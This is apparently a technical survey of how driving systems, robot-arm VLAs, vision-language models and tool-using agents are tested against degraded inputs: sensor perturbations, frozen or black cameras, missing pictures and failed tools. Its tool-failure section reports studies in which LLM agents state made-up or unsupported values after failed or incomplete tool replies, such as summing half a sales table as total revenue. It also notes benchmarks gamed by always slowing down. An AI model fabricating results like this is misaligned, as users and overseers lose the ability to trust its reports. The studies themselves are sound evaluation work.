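In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a Volkswagen Passat with 72 perturbations, or deliberate alterations of sensor data (41 for cameras and 31 for lidar). The camera perturbations came from the tool described in *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026). They applied the perturbations first to recordings, then to recordings replayed on the car's computer, and finally to live sensor data as the car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public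 street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars jutting into the lane.

The tests covered two driving systems. One was a small neural network, trained on 292,000 images from the same street, that turned camera images into steering commands. The other used lidar and separate modules for perception, planning and control. Its perception module grouped nearby laser points into boxes by geometric rules, so only the camera system is a learned agent in the sense used here.

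As in the racing simulator, a small program received each raw picture or laser scan, altered it and republished it for the driving software. Pictures kept their original format and timestamp, and neither driving system had to be modified.

Weather was harder to imitate for lidar. Two detailed physical models of snowfall took more than 20 seconds per scan, while the car needed a result within 200 milliseconds. The researchers replaced them with a simple rule for how likely each laser point is to survive:

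P = exp(−αd)

Here *d* is the distance to the point in metres, and α sets the severity. With α = 0.02, an illustrative value, 82% of points survive at 10 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. The program chooses at random which points to delete, and adds false points close to the sensor, where real snow or fog would reflect the laser. Applying the simplified snow took 1.6 milliseconds per scan.

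The researchers altered a 128-second recording and measured the mean squared error between the resulting steering output and its normal value. An error of 1.0 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 57 degrees at the steering wheel, and an error of 0.1 to about 18 degrees. Eight of the 41 camera perturbations averaged more than 1.0 across the severity levels. Even those with low averages could cause sharp jerks, and all but one of the 41 turned the wheel by more than a sixth of a revolution on at least one frame. For lidar, the researchers measured the share of normally detected objects that the system still detected, and nearly half of the perturbations reduced it by 10% or less.

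In replay on the car's computer, five camera perturbations, including fog and rain, exceeded the limit of 33 milliseconds per picture, and eleven of the lidar perturbations exceeded 200 milliseconds at their slowest. The researchers left the slow ones out of the road tests. Blanking out patches of the picture took 0.16 milliseconds, so speed would not prevent a road test of a blackout.

In the live driving tests, the researchers started each perturbation at its highest severity and tried lower levels only if the car failed. The table gives some of the camera results.

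| Perturbation | Average error on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at four of five severities |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Passed at the highest severity |
| Evened-out contrast (histogram equalisation) | 0.65 | Passed at the highest severity |
| Darkening | 0.56 | Failed only at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Failed at the three highest severities |
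| Blur as if through rough glass | 0.23 | Failed at the three highest severities |
| Coarse pixels | 0.10 | Failed at the highest severity, 72% of the way |
| High-pass filter (keeps only fine detail) | 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity, 96% of the way |

Lidar results were at least as hard to predict. One method of thinning the laser points left the system with 74% of its normal detections, yet the car passed at the highest severity. Scattered false readings ("impulse noise") left it with 96%, but the car failed at all three severity levels. The researchers noticed parked cars briefly vanishing from the system's view and reappearing, which hardly changes an average over many frames but may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

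### How well recordings predict the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that results on recordings poorly predict what happens on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between offline error and failure rate was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40. None of the five worst camera settings offline was among the five worst on the road.

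That last figure is less damning than it sounds, because the 119 road runs average roughly one per setting, which makes a setting's failure rate nearly always 0 or 1. About three dozen camera settings failed, and with so many tied, the choice of the "worst five" is largely arbitrary.

The offline ranking matched the road results fairly well at both ends. Six camera perturbations had an average offline error above 1.0 and were fast enough to test on the road, and all six made the car fail at three or more severities. The car passed at the highest severity with nearly all the perturbations whose error was below 0.2. The ranking failed in the middle, where raindrops did no harm but JPEG compression, with less than half the error, sent the car off course. The coarse pixels and the high-pass filter are the more worrying exceptions, because anyone using the recordings to choose road tests would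 have left them out.

Earlier simulator studies found a similar asymmetry. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), whenever the two methods disagreed, offline testing gave the more optimistic result, because small steering errors accumulate only in a closed loop. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues found in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) that large offline errors always led to severe safety violations, but that offline tests missed many violations that appeared in closed-loop runs. They found no way to use offline results to reduce the amount of closed-loop testing. In the Passat tests, however, raindrops caused a fairly large error without doing harm, perhaps because rapid errors to the left and right cancel out. Evened-out contrast made the steering more jittery than any other perturbation did, and the car still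 finished.

A better offline measure might narrow the gap. The newer offline score that Wang and colleagues examined tracked closed-loop results well, but they were ranking different models in normal conditions, not different faults in one model. Even in normal conditions, the collision part of the score predicted closed-loop driving scores weakly (0.45), while progress along the route predicted them much better (0.83).

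A large error on recorded data is a good reason to fix the agent before anyone puts it on a road, but the agent still needs a closed-loop test even if the error is small.

### Training on the perturbations, and the limits of the study

The researchers then retrained the camera model on its original pictures plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. They drove the original and retrained models along the whole street in bad real-world conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The retrained model completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one, on the wet road. In normal conditions, each model completed all three of its runs, and the retrained model kept slightly closer to the reference path.

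This is a striking result for such simple picture effects, but some of the gain could come from the extra training itself, because no third model was given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures. The artificial raindrops may also be a poor imitation of real ones. At the highest severity they had not stopped the original model, but real raindrops stopped it in all three runs. The real-rain runs used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference.

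All the road results come from one car on one street, and the camera model was trained on the same street, though in a different season. The model is also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might fail on different perturbations.

The study has a more basic limitation for degenerate inputs, because nearly all its perturbations degrade the camera picture but leave much of the information in place. The closest to a missing picture are heavy darkening and blanked-out patches, and the car failed at the highest severity of both. The camera model also could not have responded correctly to a full blackout, because it controlled only the steering and could not stop the car, whose speed was fixed at 20 km/h.

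## A worked test: blacking out and freezing a robot's cameras

Unlike the Passat's steering model, a robot arm can respond to a black image by slowing down, stopping or working from a second camera. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues at Seoul National University disabled one camera at a time on such an arm. They measured whether the arm finished its task and what it did to its surroundings.

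### The set-up

The researchers tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and produce robot commands. The company Physical Intelligence introduced one in *π0.5* (2025). The other is NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 (2026), an open model with three billion parameters. Both received further training on demonstrations from *LIBERO* (2023), a simulated tabletop benchmark. The tests used three of its task sets, Spatial, Object and Goal, with ten tasks each. In every Spatial task, the robot has to put a bowl on a plate.

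The scene camera watches the table from outside. The wrist camera moves with the hand and shows the gripper and what is in front of it. A robot may also have proprioception, a sense of its own position from sensors in its joints. Here this was eight numbers giving the position and orientation of the hand and the positions of its two fingers. The researchers trained each model once with these numbers and once without, because the version of π0.5 released for LIBERO does not use them.

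The researchers either blacked out the affected camera or froze its picture at the moment the fault began. In one experiment the fault began with the first picture, and in another it began shortly after the gripper closed. The later fault began after the fingers had been less than 2 cm apart for three steps, plus a random delay of up to ten steps. This condition is also met when the gripper closes on nothing.

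### Success rates

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot finished its task when the fault was present from the start. Each figure comes from 450 episodes, with 15 starting arrangements for each of 30 tasks.

| Input | π0.5 | π0.5 without proprioception | GR00T | GR00T without proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 93.1 | 94.4 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Scene camera black | 28.9 | 9.1 | 51.6 | 34.4 |
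| Scene camera frozen | 5.8 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Freezing a camera hurt performance more than blacking it out, and for models with proprioception, losing the wrist camera hurt more than losing the scene camera. Proprioception made little difference when both cameras worked, so a tester who looked only at normal conditions would have seen no reason to include it. The results below are for models with proprioception unless otherwise noted.

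Earlier tests with black images gave similar results. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found success rates near zero with both cameras black, but between 43% and 67% for three models that still had the wrist camera. Five of the six models in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) depended more on the wrist camera, but the sixth, LaWAM, succeeded in 35% of episodes with only the scene camera and in 1% with only the wrist camera.

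### What the robot did while it was failing

A robot that stops dead and a robot that sweeps everything off the table both score zero for success. The researchers therefore also recorded contact, force and joint motion in the 150 Spatial episodes of each condition. These are the results for π0.5 with a wrist-camera fault from the start:

| Measure | Working | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
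| Steps in contact with an object other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes in which another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Episodes with a force above 100 N for five steps (0.25 s) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Episodes in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Both faults ruin the task, but only freezing makes the robot dangerous to its surroundings. At least one of GR00T's joints exceeded its speed limit in 82.0% of episodes with the wrist camera frozen, compared with 3.3% with it blacked out.

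Part of such a gap could come from timing. Recording stopped when the robot finished its task, so a failing robot had longer to hit something. In a separate comparison limited to the first 105 steps, about five seconds, π0.5 still disturbed other objects in 2.0% of episodes under wrist blackout and 23.3% under wrist freezing. The force figure is limited because it includes contact between parts of the robot itself, and the recordings do not show what was touching what.

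The thresholds are also a matter of choice. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set stricter limits on movement (5 mm) and looser ones on force (200 N, with no minimum duration), and added others, such as a limit on tilting a held object. Fifteen models with success rates above 90% still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes, even with working cameras. A harm rate under a camera fault therefore means little without the same robot's rate, by the same measure, when its cameras work.

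### Why an old picture can be worse than none

A frozen picture is still correct at the moment it freezes. The researchers compared the direction of each hand-movement command with that in a matching episode with working cameras, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. With the wrist view frozen, the median was 0.99 or higher in the first second for both models. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, it was down to −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, so the commands were no longer related to the right direction. With the wrist view blacked out, it was still about 0.75 for both.

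A likely explanation is that the hand moves towards the bowl while the frozen picture still shows the bowl at its starting distance, so the model keeps commanding an approach that the hand has already made. A black picture doesn't show a false distance, and the model can still use the scene camera and its proprioception.

The timing of the harm fits this account. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper closed, π0.5 broke its joint-speed limits no more often under freezing than under blackout for the first 2.5 seconds, so a one-second freeze test would have revealed almost none of the harm. Over the whole episode, freezing raised the share of episodes with a violation by 6.7 percentage points, and by 27.3 points without proprioception.

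A delayed picture that keeps updating does much less damage than a frozen one, because its age stays constant. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Its success rate fell from 92.6% to 76.2% when both cameras ran three frames behind, and to 3.05% when both were frozen.

### Where blackout is worse

Blacking out a camera did more harm than freezing it when the robot might already be holding something. With the wrist camera blacked out after the gripper had closed, π0.5 without proprioception dropped the target in 28.7% of episodes, against 6.7% with the camera frozen. For GR00T without proprioception, the figures were 42.7% and 6.7%. An image frozen just after the grasp still shows the fingers around the object, which may be enough to keep them closed.

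The gap nearly disappeared with proprioception, which includes the finger positions. π0.5 dropped the target in six episodes under wrist blackout and three under wrist freezing, while GR00T dropped it in ten and six, respectively. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Starting the failure later also changed which camera mattered most. In the Spatial tasks, π0.5 never succeeded when the wrist camera froze at the start, but it succeeded in 69.3% of episodes when the camera froze after the gripper closed. Freezing the scene camera at that point still cut success to 6.7%, presumably because the robot had yet to find the plate.

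### Hiding part of the picture

To find out which parts of an image the models needed, the researchers hid chosen items from one camera but left them on the table. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and to zero for GR00T, with or without proprioception, even though the scene camera still showed every object.

That is worse than a black wrist picture, which left π0.5 with 21.3% and GR00T with 8.0% on the same tasks. π0.5 also disturbed other objects in 20.0% of episodes, ten times as often as under blackout over the same number of steps. The two results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to frozen pictures. An ordinary-looking picture of an empty table also gives the robot false information, which it acts on.

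Proprioception could partly replace seeing the robot's own arm. With the arm and palm hidden from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and 63.3% with it. But joint sensors cannot locate a bowl, and at close range the models made poor use of the scene camera to find one. The researchers showed π0.5 a target shifted 3 cm in only one of its two camera images. When the hand was within 6 cm of the target, the typical command shifted by 87% of the full correction if the wrist camera showed the move, and by 3% if the scene camera did.

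### Ten trials on a real arm

The researchers also trained π0.5 to put a block in a bowl with a real WidowX arm and ran ten trials per condition, with faults present from the start of each trial.

| Input | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Scene camera black | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| Wrist camera black | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
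| Wrist camera frozen | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

Ten trials are enough to show that losing the wrist camera breaks this model on this task. They are too few to show whether freezing the scene camera is worse than blacking it out, because a gap as large as nine against five would turn up about one time in seven even if the two faults were equally harmful. They are even less informative about rare accidents, since an event that never happens in ten trials could have a true rate of one in four. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes for any claim about a single task.

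The intervals also cover only random variation between trials in one set-up. *LIBERO-VPro* reports ten trials on each of two tasks with a different arm, a Franka. With the scene camera black, π0.5 succeeded in 0 of 10 trials on one task and 1 of 10 on the other, after succeeding in every trial of both with working cameras. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between these results and the nine out of ten in the other set-up, so the arm, the tasks or the training must account for it.

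In two of the WidowX's nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something other than the target, which never happened with working cameras. The real robot, too, could therefore succeed at the task while behaving unsafely. But freezing did not consistently bring the real arm closer to its joint limits, so the simulator's more alarming joint results still lack support from tests on a real robot.

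### Two remedies and their side effects

One remedy was to retrain π0.5 with a black picture from one camera in 20% of the training samples, a form of sensor dropout. In the Spatial tasks, training with black scene pictures raised success under scene blackout from 22% to 94% without reducing normal performance. It also raised success under scene freezing from 2.7% to 53%, although the training included no frozen pictures. The 53% is the average of two training runs, which reached 45% and 61%. Most of the study's other results come from a single training run per model, so differences of about ten points between models may be unreliable.

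The benefit did not carry over to the other camera. After training with black scene pictures, π0.5 succeeded in 14% of episodes under wrist blackout. Training with black wrist pictures raised its success rate from 21% to 73% under wrist blackout and from zero to 30% under wrist freezing. GR00T gained almost nothing under wrist freezing.

Retraining reduced some harms and increased others. With the scene camera frozen, the retrained π0.5 disturbed other objects in 6.0% of episodes, down from 25.3%. The robot without proprioception still never finished its task with the wrist camera frozen after training with black wrist images. That training cut its share of steps with excessive joint speed from 2.9% to 0.4%, but raised its share of steps in contact with the wrong objects from 5.9% to 10.0%.

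The other remedy needs no retraining. A VLA turns each picture into embeddings, lists of numbers that the rest of the model processes. Whenever a picture was entirely black or identical to the previous one, the researchers replaced its embeddings with averages from normal pictures. This raised π0.5's success rate from 6% to 68% under scene freezing and from 23% to 65% under scene blackout.

Under scene blackout, however, the share of episodes with disturbed objects doubled, from 6.7% to 13.3%. The researchers suggest that a black picture suppresses movement, and that the average picture sets the robot moving again without showing it where anything is. When the wrist camera failed around the moment of the grasp, the replacement also lowered success, from 77% to 51% under blackout and from 69% to 47% under freezing.

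### What another tester should copy

- Test blackout and freezing separately. With a failed wrist camera, freezing made π0.5 disturb other objects in eight times as many episodes.
- Disable each camera in turn, because the important one differs between models, as LaWAM shows.
- Start the fault at several points in the task. The embedding replacement looks like a clear gain if every fault begins with the first picture.
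- Keep a frozen picture frozen for at least several seconds, since the commands look normal for the first one.
- Measure contact, force, joint speed and drops with working cameras too, and measure all of them again after any repair. Blackout training made one kind of harm rarer and another more common in the same robot.
- Use the same starting arrangements and the same time window in every condition, so that a robot that fails slowly does not look worse merely because it ran for longer.
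- Train the model more than once if the budget allows. The same recipe gave 45% in one run and 61% in another.

The study has no score for stopping safely, and a tester should add one. Yu and colleagues fitted π0 with a monitor that halted the arm in all 2,000 episodes with frozen cameras. Judged only by success rate, the robot with the monitor scores 0% and ranks below the one without it, which scored 3%.

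## Testing whether an agent notices that its input is missing

A car that stops when its camera goes black may be responding to the lost image, or it may stop most of the time anyway. Input ablation helps distinguish these cases. The tester removes or replaces one input, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares the agent's actions with and without the change.

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, are convenient to test this way because a tester can repeat the same question with as many pictures as needed. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on VLMs that had to control simulated vehicles without any training for the task.

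### Replacing the picture and nothing else

The main test uses 144 pictures of simulated roads seen from above. For each picture, the model receives the same written prompt and must choose STOP, SLOW, STRAIGHT, LEFT or RIGHT. The researchers record its action for the true picture and then repeat the request with these changes:

| What the model receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The same picture again | How often the model contradicts itself |
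| A uniform grey picture | Whether the picture affects the action at all |
| Random coloured pixels | Whether any of the picture's content matters |
| Another frame from the same scenario | Whether this particular frame matters |
| A frame from a different scenario | Whether the traffic situation matters |
| No picture | Whether the prompt alone produces the action |
| The picture flipped across the road | Whether left and right decisions follow the picture |

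The results for four large models show why it is a mistake to test with only the grey picture, as many testers would. Each figure is the share of pictures for which the model's action changed.

| Model | Same picture again | Grey picture | Different scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2% | 60% | 67% |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 13% | 78% | 52% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 79% | 77% | 79% |

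MiniCPM chose SLOW for 142 of the 144 real pictures and STOP whenever the picture was grey, random or missing. It can distinguish a road from no road, but what is on the road makes almost no difference to its choice. A test that used only the grey picture would still rank it as more dependent on its camera than any other model.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a lower score and uses the picture much better. It typically chose STOP when the car ahead was 5 metres away, SLOW at 27 metres and LEFT at 33 metres, and it always chose STOP without a usable picture. Replacing the real picture with a grey one left its action unchanged in 40% of cases only because it had already chosen STOP for those real pictures. The score therefore depends on the test pictures as well as the model. A tester who used only pictures of blocked roads would have found that the model's action hardly depended on the picture.

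A grey picture and no picture can also give opposite results. SmolVLM, a small model, kept its original action for 90% of the pictures when they turned grey, but for only 10% when it received no picture.

### Subtracting the model's disagreement with itself

Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical requests, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The tests therefore send the same picture twice and measure how often the action changes between the two calls. Changes under the grey picture mean little unless they are clearly more frequent than this noise floor.

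Kimi-K3 shows how much this matters. The grey picture changed its action in 111 of 144 cases, an apparent dependence of 0.771. But sending the true picture a second time changed its action in 114 cases, or 0.792. Subtracting one from the other gives

0.771 − 0.792 = −0.021

so nothing remains of the apparent dependence. Without the repeated calls, the researchers would have concluded that the model used its camera, because a standard statistical test found a link between the type of picture and the action (p < 0.0001).

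The subtraction is noisy, and an identical run half an hour earlier gave +0.160. The researchers therefore also require the raw score to exceed 1.5 times the noise floor, and Kimi-K3 fails that rule in both runs. A model that contradicts itself on more than two-thirds of the pictures cannot pass it.

Although Kimi-K3 failed the test, the picture probably does shift the odds of its actions a little, because such a low p-value would be very unlikely if the model drew its actions at random with the same odds for every type of picture. But a model that answers inconsistently for about four pictures in five is useless as a driver either way. The result also applies only to the settings that the researchers used. With a tighter limit on output length, the model ran out of room before answering in 60% of calls.

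### Refusals, and telling left from right

A model may also respond to a grey picture without choosing an action, for example by refusing. One model gave no readable action for 54 of the 144 grey pictures, but for only one of the real ones. When the researchers counted unreadable replies as a kind of action, they found a strong link between picture and response (0.46 on a scale from 0, none, to 1, complete). Among the readable actions alone, the link was zero, so the grey picture affected whether this model gave a readable action but not which one it chose.

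In some of the driving runs, the software slowed the car whenever it could not read the model's reply. The log recorded these slowdowns separately, so they did not count as the model's decisions.

The flipped picture swaps the left and right lanes, so a model that chose LEFT because the left lane was free should now choose RIGHT. Qwen2.5-VL-72B never switched in 50 attempts, nor did Cosmos3 in 13. Qwen did not choose RIGHT for any picture in the test, and its LEFT answers seem to have meant only that the road was clear. Both models had passed the tests of whether they respond to distance.

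The pictures contained enough information to pass the mirror test. A simple program that measured positions from the pixels estimated the distance to the car ahead to within 9 centimetres on average, and it switched direction between the two versions every time. However, the test assumes that neither side is preferable. Where traffic rules favour overtaking on the left, a good driver with both lanes free would choose LEFT for both versions.

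### How always slowing down won

An agent that ignores its camera can also get good driving scores, as the constant-speed program on Bench2Drive showed. To measure how well such agents can score, de Curtò and colleagues drove the simulated highway 32 times with each of several fixed rules.

| Driver | Runs with a crash | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always SLOW | 1 of 32 (3.1%) | 514 m |
| Script that knows the true positions | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 445 m |
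| Random actions | 25 of 32 (78.1%) | 339 m |
| Always STRAIGHT | 32 of 32 (100%) | 146 m |

The benchmark rewards progress and penalises collisions, and always slowing down does well on both. The car cannot fully stop in the simulator, so SLOW still means about 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car keeps making progress, avoids most crashes and loses almost no score for being too cautious. A model that brakes at everything can therefore get the same score as one that brakes because it sees a truck.

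De Curtò and colleagues call the scripted controller a weak reference because it drives straight on at high speed by default, which causes collisions. A better script might well beat the constant rule, so the result doesn't show that knowing where the other cars are is useless. It does show that a VLM needs to beat the constant rule before its score counts as evidence that it uses its visual input.

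Crash rates for the VLMs were just as uninformative. Qwen3.5-9B chose SLOW in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in one of 12 runs, while the program that measured positions accurately from the pixels crashed in two. Control runs that penalise needless braking would distinguish agents that avoid crashes by using the image from those that avoid them by driving slowly.

### Three responses to a missing picture

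In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open vision-language models with at most eight billion parameters each on questions such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. When the models received no usable picture, they often gave confident driving advice, though they sometimes refused. The main text gives examples of this but no rate, and the examples come from questions chosen because models had failed on them.

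Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found nearly the opposite with Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google. They removed the pictures from 2,991 answerable driving questions, and the model declined to answer 2,884 of them (96%).

In a separate experiment by de Curtò and colleagues, a Gemma 4 model directed a simulated rover by choosing an action every second. When given a blank picture, it chose STOP at all 5,000 steps.

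| Study | Picture | Permitted answers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangisetty and colleagues | Blank | Yes or no, sometimes with an explanation | Often confident advice, sometimes a refusal |
| Nguyen and colleagues | None | A list of labels that includes abstaining | Abstained on 96% of questions |
| de Curtò and colleagues | Blank | Five driving actions, including STOP | STOP every time |

The permitted answers probably explain much of the difference. A model that must reply yes or no cannot report that it sees nothing without disobeying the prompt. If it disobeys, Gangisetty and colleagues record the reply as unclear and leave it out of the accuracy figures, so an honest reply gets no credit. Nguyen and colleagues included abstention among the permitted answers.

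The rover could not abstain, but it could stop, which is sensible for a blind vehicle, and the model did so at every step. With a working camera, it still chose STOP at 82% of steps and reached its goal in 8 of 25 runs, compared with 14 for random choices. The rise from 82% to 100% suggests that the picture had some effect, but stopping every time is much weaker evidence that the model noticed the missing input, because it stopped at most steps anyway.

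The result also depends on the prompt. De Curtò and colleagues found that a grey picture changed SmolVLM's action in 11% of cases with the standard prompt, 53% with a minimal prompt, and 0% with a prompt that included worked examples. Another prompt included a warning that earlier controllers had failed by repeating one action and that different pictures must produce different actions. With that warning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B became more repetitive, and the share of its most common action rose from 37% to 93%.

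The three studies also used different models and tasks. None gave one model the same questions with and without the option to abstain, so the explanation is likely but untested. Anyone running such a test can check it with little extra work by asking each question both ways.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two mechanisms to explain why a model answers a question about a picture when the picture is missing. The model may guess from the wording of the question, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, based on activity inside two open models, mainly for questions about medical images. If it is right, rewriting questions to remove clues to the answer would prevent only the guessing.

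### Pictures that show too little

Many faults remove only part of an agent's evidence, which is harder to notice than losing all of it. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models notice by asking each question twice. For example, when the question is whether a pedestrian is moving, one version gives the model several frames taken at different times, and the model should answer. The other version gives it a single frame, and it should abstain because one frame cannot show movement, even if the pedestrian is perfectly visible.

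The model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly. This is a good scoring rule because a model that always abstains scores zero, and so does one that never abstains. A human reviewer checked 120 of the pairs and agreed that the fuller version was sufficient in 117 cases and that the reduced version was insufficient in 117.

Across 2,830 pairs, Gemma-4-12B answered 67% of the fuller versions correctly and abstained on 69% of the reduced ones, but it got both right in only 44% of pairs. That was still the best result among five models, followed by Qwen3-VL-8B with 17%. Training on such pairs raised the two models' scores to 81% and 83%, respectively, on new scenes that had the same kinds of missing evidence as the training pairs.

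The results were worst on questions about whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. With pictures from only one moment, Gemma-4-12B abstained on none of the 161 such questions. With no pictures, it abstained on all but about 19 of the 2,991 reduced questions, and so on at least about 142 of these 161. A picture of an ordinary street was enough to make it answer, much as a frozen picture kept the robot arm moving when a black one did not.

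Whether abstaining is right here is debatable. The reference answers come from fixed rules that use frames from before and after the moment in question, but a real driver with one clear view of the road has to act, and slowing down may be reasonable.

Testers could simply ask the model whether it has enough information. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well this works with ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model part of the input, asked whether that was enough and whether the rest would change the answer, and then supplied the rest.

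| Median result | Film genres, from a plot summary or a poster | Driving questions, from three of six cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that its answer would change | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| Answer did change | 70.1% | 28.7% |
| Share of changed answers for which the model had said its input was insufficient | 13.9% | 58.6% |

The models gave more warning in the driving task, but that task had only 55 questions. The study also compares a model's answers with each other rather than with the correct answers, so a changed answer is not necessarily a better one.

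The prompt may have discouraged warnings, because it said the models could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that sentence for two of the models, predicted changes in the film task rose from 10% to 32%. But across the four alternative wordings they tried, answers still changed more often than the models predicted in 52 of 64 settings. Asking a model whether it has seen enough therefore can't replace restoring the input and comparing the answers.

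### When a software tool fails

Many language-model agents use software tools, for example to read files or query databases. To test these agents, developers place a program between the agent and the tool that replaces the tool's reply with an error, an empty result or damaged data. *AgentCheck* (2026) pairs twelve such faults with pass criteria. After a timeout, the agent must acknowledge the failure and not make up a value. After an empty result, it must treat the information as missing rather than as a negative finding. An empty allergy record, for instance, does not show that a patient has no allergies.

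In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool call fail. In 14.1% of 688 responses, the model stated a value that the tool had not supplied or, very rarely, gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool's reply was marked as an error.

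| Tool's reply | Status in the reply | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters instead of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |

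The definition of dishonesty is broad. Giving the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, although it would fool few users and is far less dangerous than inventing a balance of $4,182.30.

Agents working on longer tasks do not always report even an obvious error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs with injected faults, the agents found the right answer 46% of the time, often by another route. They reported the problem or gave no result in 37% of runs, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17%. The rate of these wrong or unsupported answers ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B.

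When agents met a permission error, they honestly reported that they had failed in 78% of runs and fabricated a result in 15%. When the data were incomplete, they fabricated a result in 38%. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, although the true total was 48,750. When the data were incomplete or malformed, agents repeated the request at most once in 91% of runs.

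Incomplete data was thus the most dangerous fault in this study, while cut-off replies were nearly harmless in the tests by Sethi and colleagues. In the bank example, the cut removes the one value that the user asked for, so the gap is obvious, whereas half a sales table can look complete and its sum can pass for the total. A tester who wants a demanding fault should therefore remove data in a way that leaves a plausible answer.

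The tester also has to check that the fault took effect. Kaynar and colleagues triggered the incomplete-data fault in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. They kept these runs in their results, so the 38% probably understates the problem.

Telling an agent to be honest helps only when it can detect that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrications after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, but those from incomplete data stayed at about 40%. A program that looked for the answer's figures in the tools' replies did not reduce these either, because a sum of the rows received agrees with those rows even when others are missing.

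Sethi and colleagues had more success with a specific instruction to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool call in their benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The benchmark should also include control runs in which the tool works, including some where an empty result is the correct answer.

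## Testing with inactive, random and obstructive opponents or partners

An agent gets information from other players, just as it does from a camera or a software tool. An opponent's movements can show where the ball is going, and a partner's movements show which jobs still need doing. When the other player stops moving, the agent loses that information even though every sensor works.

This is easy to test, because a motionless opponent only has to send "do nothing" at every step. An agent that beats a competent player should also beat one that does nothing, so if it loses, its policy probably depends on something that the usual opponent does.

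### A Pong opponent that stops moving

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. Researchers usually train agents on the Atari version, in which the opponent's paddle is programmed to move up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle stays at nearly the same height as the ball, so an agent can learn the ball's height from the paddle's position.

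This shortcut does no harm as long as the opponent follows its rule, so normal scores cannot reveal it. Maps of the pixels that most influence the agent do not reveal it either. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work in which such maps looked right, highlighting the ball and both paddles, although the agent was using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

They therefore changed the opponent. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while it runs, because the source code of the Atari games is not public. In the Lazy Enemy variant, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height while the ball travels towards the agent, so the paddle stays still. Once the agent has hit the ball back, the opponent moves normally again. An earlier paper on the software, *HackAtari* (2024), describes the same design.

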